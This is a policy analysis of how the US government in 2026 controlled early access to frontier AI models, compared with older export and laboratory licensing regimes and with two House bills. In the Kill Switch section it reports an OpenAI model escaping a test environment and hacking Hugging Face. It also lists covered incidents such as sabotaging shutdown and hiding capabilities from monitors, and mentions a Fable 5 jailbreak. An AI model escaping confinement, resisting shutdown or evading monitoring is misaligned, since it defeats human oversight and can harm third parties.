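In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right called on the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the big companies had read the framework, while developers of open-source models had largely been left out of the preview. Companies that know the rules can schedule their tests and choose their safeguards to fit them, while smaller competitors have to guess, as British exporters did when ministers quietly relaxed the guidelines on sales to Iraq.

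The government has sound reasons to keep part of the framework secret. If it published its test of hacking ability, developers could train their models to score just below the threshold, and attackers could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. But officials could keep the test questions classified and still publish the deadlines, the criteria for partners and the name of the office that decides.

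The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed unanswered questions about it, including which models it covers and who has access to it. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework.

### Who is on the list?

There have been several lists of early users, and the public knows little about the later ones.

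| Model | Early users | Who chose them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, from April | About 50 organizations, then about 150 more in over 15 countries | Anthropic, with published criteria |
| Mythos 5, from June 9 | A small number of Glasswing partners | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5, from June 26 | More than 100 American companies and institutions | The Commerce Secretary, in an unpublished annex |
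| GPT-5.6, from June 26 | A small group | OpenAI, with government approval according to press reports |

Fatimah (2026) gives the figure of more than 100 companies in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, and adds that it was unclear which companies were included. Anthropic described them as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Mythos 5 may therefore have reached more organizations after June 26 than before the shutdown, but the list was much shorter than Glasswing's and left out Glasswing's foreign partners. A European power company that Anthropic had judged important enough to protect would still have had to wait for Mythos 5, though it could presumably still use the older Mythos Preview.

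It isn't clear who keeps the list now. Lutnick controlled the June annex, but the executive order gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role and puts the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of designing the framework. CNBC's sources describe a decision by the White House. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Sacks had stepped back from daily work, that another architect of the policy was preparing to leave, and that influence was moving to a broader group of officials.

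The only public criterion is the order's statement that early access should promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. This criterion would cover a water utility or a bank, but it doesn't help in choosing between two banks.

Companies want to be on the list. In September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and reported that people outside the administration were confused about the program. No rejected company appears to have described its experience publicly. Some may not know whether they were considered, and those that do may not want to annoy officials who could still add them.

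Companies also take applications directly. On October 6 Anthropic opened a program with three levels of access for security professionals, including access to Mythos 5.1, and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. When it released Mythos 5.2 on November 9, it again invited organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply. Officials therefore don't seem to pick every user. They may approve only the first partners for a new model, or they may also check the applicants Anthropic accepts. The framework that presumably settles this is unpublished, so an applicant whom Anthropic turns down can't be sure who made the decision.

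### Licensing by another name?

Critics from different political camps call the result a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the executive order creates an involuntary preapproval regime in practice. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes much the same argument but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. A person familiar with the June events told Axios that the system works because companies will not defy the White House.

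As the government says, no statute or published rule requires a company to get approval before it releases a model. But Kenneth Culp Davis defined discretion by the effective limits on an official's power. In June, officials showed that they could remove a model from the market within a day, and one of them told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. A developer that hears this will probably ask for permission whether or not the law requires it.

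Supporters can reply that having no review would have been worse, because one company would have decided alone whether to release a tool that could help attack banks and power grids, and it would have made money by releasing it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but says it should do so through a process set by statute that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

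Sacks had defended the June controls, but by mid-July he was warning that the United States could lose the AI race by slowing itself down with rules that other countries would ignore. His warning followed Moonshot's release of Kimi K3, which largely matched Fable and GPT-5.6.

### Was Anthropic singled out?

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. It had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk. When the June letter went only to Anthropic, some people suspected retaliation, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted at the time. Sacks denied any connection between the letter and the dispute.

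The government treated the two companies differently, to Anthropic's disadvantage. OpenAI received a request before its launch and could keep serving a small group, while Anthropic received an order that carried penalties after its launch and lost every user of both models. Anthropic's tests also suggest that officials acted against Fable 5 over something GPT-5.5 could do without a jailbreak.

Officials told Axios that the flaw in Fable 5 worried them more than the same flaw in weaker models, which didn't meet the bar that Mythos had set. They also say they tried persuasion first and Anthropic refused. When OpenAI had a more capable model ready two weeks later, they restricted that one too, which is hard to explain if their only aim was to punish Anthropic.

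The comparison has the same weakness as the one for Loral's satellite waiver, because no company on good terms with the president released a model like Fable 5 and had a jailbreak reported to the Treasury Secretary. The government could reduce the suspicion by publishing other models' results on the test that Fable 5 supposedly failed, which the four House members asked for in June.

The Center for American Progress raises the possibility that officials could use the partner list to secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the Democratic National Committee. With a secret list, the Democrats might not find out until after the election. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the list this way.

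## What the earlier regimes imply for access to frontier AI

Officials who choose the first users of a frontier model ask much the same questions as a licensing officer at BIS: who the applicant is, what it will do with the technology and whether it will keep its promises. But most people use a frontier model on its developer's servers, without taking possession of it as they would a chip or a vial of bacteria. Some lessons from the older regimes therefore apply better than others.

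### How far the comparison holds

A company that hosts its own model can record each customer's requests, limit how much the customer uses and close the account within minutes. BIS has no such control over a chip in Shenzhen. Its officers visit few buyers, whereas an AI company could check a customer's activity every day.

Slow review is harder to justify for a hosted model than for a chip, because access to the model can be withdrawn. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) hesitates partly because it can't retrieve a chip that it was wrong to approve. With a hosted model, officials could let a hospital start on Monday, have the company that runs the model review the logs that week, and end the hospital's access on Friday if something looked wrong. A mistake could still do serious harm, because a criminal could get working attack code in the first hour and keep it after losing access.

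The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is more pessimistic, arguing that export controls work only at physical chokepoints, where officials can match serial numbers, inspect storerooms and visit buyers. Online, people can open an account with an email address and disguise their location, and an American customer can forward a model's answers to someone abroad. This is a strong objection to the June order against Anthropic, which depended on each user's nationality, but a weaker one to a list of a few hundred organizations whose identities the company has verified.

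Officials can judge applicants individually only while there are few of them. BIS handles tens of thousands of applications a year, but Fable 5 reached hundreds of millions of people. If a million people and organizations applied to use a model, the government would need about 5,700 employees to process the applications in a year, assuming each handled 174, the recent ratio in BIS's licensing branch. That branch had 218 positions.

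Models also become outdated quickly. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.2 in November. A 62-day review, the average for export licenses in 2025, would have taken about 40 percent of the time between the two releases. A 95-day review, the reported average for Schedule I registration, would have taken more than 60 percent. Officials could reduce this problem by approving an organization for a series of models, much as a select agent registration covers up to three years of work.

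Early access can be worth a lot of money. A bank on the list can repair its software weeks before a bank that isn't, and an AI developer can study a competitor's best model or use that model's answers to train its own. The Center for American Progress adds that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own, perhaps one in which his family had invested. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but companies have good reason to lobby over such decisions.

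A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer log use or close accounts. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. Officials who want to keep such a model from dangerous users have to act before publication, so approving first and watching afterward would work poorly. They may also have little legal room to act. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating these models.

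### The argument for official discretion

The June restrictions weaken one argument for giving officials discretion over AI. Supporters can argue that a rule written in advance would block too much or too little, because the danger depends on what a particular model can do and who wants to use it. But the officials who had discretion used it very broadly, restricting two whole models for every foreign national. The eventual fix was much narrower: Anthropic's new classifier blocked the reported technique for all users, without anyone having to judge them individually.

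A second premise is that officials often can't reveal what they know without helping attackers. That may justify keeping test questions secret, but not hiding the standard for choosing users. The select agent program, for example, publishes both its list of dangerous pathogens and the facts that disqualify people from handling them.

Threats may also appear faster than Congress or an agency can write rules. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) raise the concern that ordinary rulemaking could be too slow for AI. The best reply is that the need for speed justifies letting officials act first and explain soon afterward, but not letting them keep a restriction in place indefinitely. Discretion hasn't generally made the government quick either, as the wait for export licenses shows.

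The argument also assumes that officials will choose better than the companies, which have a conflict of interest because they profit from releasing their models. But an old objection to regulation is that regulators often lack the information to make the right decisions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledges this objection in a June 2026 essay that argues for regulation, though he has an interest in the question too. Outside testers could help with both the conflict of interest and the lack of information if neither the company nor the White House could choose the result.

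### The argument against it

Critics object that the government hasn't published its standards. On June 26 the Foundation for American Innovation went further, saying the administration itself didn't seem to know which safety measures would satisfy it. Officials could reply that they needed to decide a few cases before writing a sensible rule, as BIS did with chip exports in 2022. That defense was reasonable in June but became much weaker after the White House finished its framework in August and kept it secret.

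Officials who work from unpublished standards may well treat similar applicants differently, but publishing the standards wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. The ten disability agencies that GAO tested shared one legal definition of disability and still often disagreed. If a published standard were "strengthens critical infrastructure", a bank would know what to put in its application, but two officials could still disagree about whether to approve it.

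Critics also expect secrecy to encourage political choices. The study of tariff relief supports their concern about politics, but the decisions that favored Republican donors were public. Publication let researchers find the pattern but didn't prevent it.

Taking discretion over who may use frontier AI away from officials would leave much of it with the companies, as when Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners. A critic of government lists therefore has to explain why a private list would be fairer, or propose rules for both.

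These arguments support a power to stop a dangerous model quickly more than a power to choose its users. Secrecy and speed can matter a great deal in an emergency, but officials deciding which of two banks may use a model usually have time to apply published criteria and give reasons.

### Four applicants, three procedures

Suppose that a new model is as good at hacking as Mythos 5, and that organizations need official permission to use it before the public can. Four of them apply:

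- The security team of an Ohio hospital wants to find flaws in its patient records system.
- The New York branch of a Brazilian-owned bank wants to test its payment software.
- A rival AI developer wants to protect its own servers, but it could also learn from the model or train on its answers.
- A political party wants to secure its voter database, and perhaps to use the model in its campaign.

The table shows how they would probably fare under each of the older procedures. In the table, the export-style license also covers American users, although real export controls generally don't.

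| | Export-style license | Schedule I-style protocol review | Select-agent-style list and registration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital | Probably yes, with conditions | Probably yes, for the systems in its plan | Yes, except for staff with a disqualifying fact |
| Brazilian-owned bank | Depends on current policy and on intelligence about its owners | Probably yes, if its plan is sound | Yes, on the same terms as the hospital |
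| Rival developer | Hard to predict | Strong on competence, uncertain on public interest | Yes |
| Political party | Hard to predict, and probably secret | Depends on what reviewers think of its plan | Yes, on the same terms as its opponents |
| Likely wait | About two months, or much longer for a disputed case | About three months, or 30 days for some registered users | One to a few months for staff who are citizens; two years or more for some institutions |
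| Appeal | To the agency, with very little court review | A hearing, then an appeals court | To the department, then a court, mainly about facts |

The hospital would probably get access under all three regimes, but some would give it more freedom than others. Under protocol review, it might need new approval whenever it wanted to test equipment that wasn't in its plan. Under the select agent list, one registration would cover more work, but a security engineer who smoked marijuana on weekends could not use the model.

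The bank would have the most to gain from a fixed list. Brazil isn't on the list of state sponsors of terrorism, so the bank's Brazilian staff could qualify if nothing else disqualified them. An export officer could refuse them because of a change in policy or an intelligence report the bank would never see. That refusal might be right if the report showed that criminals controlled the bank. A records check would probably miss that unless someone had already been charged or convicted.

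None of the procedures handles the rival developer well. The developer employs some of the world's best-qualified AI researchers, so it would do well in a review of competence. But a reviewer couldn't easily tell a plan to test security from a plan to copy the model. An export-style condition could forbid the developer from training on the model's answers, and the company hosting the model could check its logs for violations. That company also wouldn't have to accept a competitor as a customer, even one with official permission.

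For the political party, the main danger is that officials could favor one side. Under an export-style license, they could approve one party, leave the other waiting and keep both files confidential. Protocol reviewers would have to judge the merit of a party's plans, a job few people would want the government to have. The list would treat both parties alike unless officials favored one at the registration step. They could do that if the rules included a clause as vague as the CDC's public health and safety ground for refusing a laboratory.

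The list with registration would therefore be the fairest starting point for these four, but Congress would need to change what is on the list, because convictions for computer crime are more relevant to a hacking model than a dishonorable discharge is. Registration might be faster than it is for laboratories, because officials would have no high-containment rooms to inspect. Someone would still have to check that outsiders couldn't get into the organization's account.

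### What reformers propose

Amodei published his essay two days before the June letter. He called for mandatory testing by a qualified outside party in four areas, including cybersecurity and biological weapons, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Under his proposal, the government could block a model if the assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions." Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. A large company can afford tests that a small one can't, so the effect on competition would depend heavily on which developers the law covered.

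In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) argues that Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process. He finds the government's legal theory plausible on its face but doubts that remote use of a model counts as an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The House would have had little reason to pass the bill if existing law clearly covered remote use.

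Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, would consider giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. Officials would have to disclose what they had done, the company could go to court, and Congress might be able to overrule them. These limits would apply whichever law the officials relied on, and they would also apply to open models. In October Conner also asked whether the secret framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

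R Street wants rules that are durable and predictable enough for other countries to build on American AI. It warns that a sudden cutoff encourages them to develop their own AI or find other suppliers. Its article on the June order doesn't set out an alternative procedure.

Some critics oppose licensing altogether. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* rejects formal government approval of models, like the FDA's approval of drugs, but describes the unexplained order against Anthropic as far worse. It favors a statute with clear standards and transparent procedures, under civilian control. The James Madison Institute objects to any coercive power, because officials could hold a model back to win political concessions. It prefers voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to which Anthropic and OpenAI have submitted models since 2024. Officials can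 learn a good deal from voluntary tests but can't use them to stop a company that ignores a bad result.

Most of these proposals concern whether a company may release a model at all. They would do little to help a hospital that officials had left off a list of early users.

### What free-speech law might require

A license for AI might count as a restriction on speech. Mark and Scher expect that a court would then treat it as an "administrative prior restraint," a system in which people need official permission to express something. Such a system can be constitutional if it has four safeguards: clear standards, a prompt decision, court review, and a requirement that the government justify a refusal.

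The June letter included almost none of these, and the ordinary export system is weak on clear standards and court review. Schedule I registration comes closer, though decisions have been slow.

It is unclear whether the safeguards are required for AI. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, as well as the text that people produce with a model. They doubt that it protects weights, which instruct a machine and mean nothing to a human reader. In the 1990s a federal district court sided with a programmer who argued that export licensing of his encryption software restrained his speech, but the Supreme Court never decided the question.

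If a court decided that a safety test targeted the content of a model's answers, the government would have to show that the test was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A content-neutral rule would face an easier standard and wouldn't need all four safeguards. Mark and Scher think the government could sometimes meet even the harder standard. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States.

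*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This makes sense, because applicants also need a clear standard and a prompt answer for ordinary business reasons.

### The FRONTIER Act

Two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The requirements increase with the size of the developer:

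- All developers of such models would have to publish a report on each new one and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
- Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to follow a published safety plan, pay for annual audits and register with the Commerce Department.
- Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire an outside verifier licensed by the department. The verifier would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

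Officials have much less discretion over registration under the bill than they do for select agents. The developer files its name, owners and contacts and pays a fee, and the bill gives officials no grounds for refusing the registration.

The Secretary would have more discretion in an emergency. He could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a present or impending risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of incident. He could start with a provisional order lasting at most 45 days, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem.

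The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. He would have to share the information he relied on and show that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, though he could renew it with a new finding. He would also have to publish it, with redactions for security and trade secrets.

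This is a great improvement on the June letter, but court review could still come too late. Except on constitutional grounds, a developer couldn't challenge a provisional order in court until a final one was issued. The public lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, so a company in Anthropic's position could lose a model and get it back without getting a court hearing.

The bill would also allow an order to cover "particular persons or categories of persons." The Secretary could therefore still limit a model to a list of users during an emergency. Only the developer could request the expedited hearing, so a hospital left off the list would have to rely on the developer to argue its case, or try to sue after a final order.

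The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue officials who tried another way. But officials might avoid this limit by giving a different reason for the restriction. The June letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence agencies would use Anthropic's models, and a future Secretary could send a similar letter and argue that the FRONTIER Act didn't apply. Congress could close this gap by extending the bill to any restriction based on what a model can do.

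*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* criticizes the bill because it omits whistleblower protections that were in an earlier proposal, the Great American AI Act. The omission matters because employees may be the first to learn that a company has hidden a dangerous incident or that officials have privately pressured it. The bill would also override some state laws on AI safety, including California's.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

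Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) the same day. That week an OpenAI model had escaped a testing environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch*.

The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop a system, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that a serious incident had occurred, he could order a company to take proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown.

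Serious incidents include:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage
- a system hiding what it can do or has done from a monitoring mechanism
- a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so lawyers could argue about whether it covers a model that escapes from a test. The jailbreak of Fable 5 probably wouldn't have been covered, because Amazon's researchers were testing the model and it did what they asked. But the bill doesn't stop the Commerce Department from using export controls in such a case.

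A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If he didn't answer within five days, the request would fail, the reverse of approval by default. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to wait for a final version of the order first. The bill would give no right to petition to a user whose account the Secretary had ordered the company to suspend. A company that disobeyed could face a fine of up to $20 million a day.

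Supporters quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu argue that reliable controls will help American companies release products faster and win customers. But as The Next Web pointed out, the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. Requiring an incident first gives officials less room for favoritism than a general power over releases would, but they might have to wait until the harm has begun.

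Neither bill appears to have become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the first as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Publishing individual decisions is the best-supported way to detect favoritism, as the study of tariff relief showed. The evidence that oversight prevents favoritism is weaker because it comes from comparing two tariff programs that differed in several ways.

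Deadlines work better when missing them has consequences. China began to allow checks on its companies after BIS threatened to blacklist them, whereas the DEA faces no penalty when its reviews of researchers run late. These cases support the FRONTIER Act's plan to make emergency orders lapse automatically, but only by analogy. Even then, an official who can renew an order every 90 days might do so out of habit.

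The case for court review rests mainly on legal principle. Going to court did not get Lyle Craker permission to grow marijuana. The possibility of a lawsuit may make officials more careful, but we have no measurement of that effect from the older regimes. Review by several departments has had mixed results, as the satellite licenses showed.

A list of disqualifying facts would make decisions more uniform, because officials would have less to decide. The select agent program shows that the government can apply such a list to thousands of people, but not that the list stops dangerous people. Nobody knows which facts would predict that someone will misuse an AI model.

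The most direct evidence about AI concerns technical safeguards, such as the classifier Anthropic added to Fable 5. But Anthropic itself reported the classifier's success rate, which covers only one technique. The June shutdown showed that a company can withdraw a model from everyone within hours, but it didn't test whether people reading the logs would notice one dangerous customer in time.
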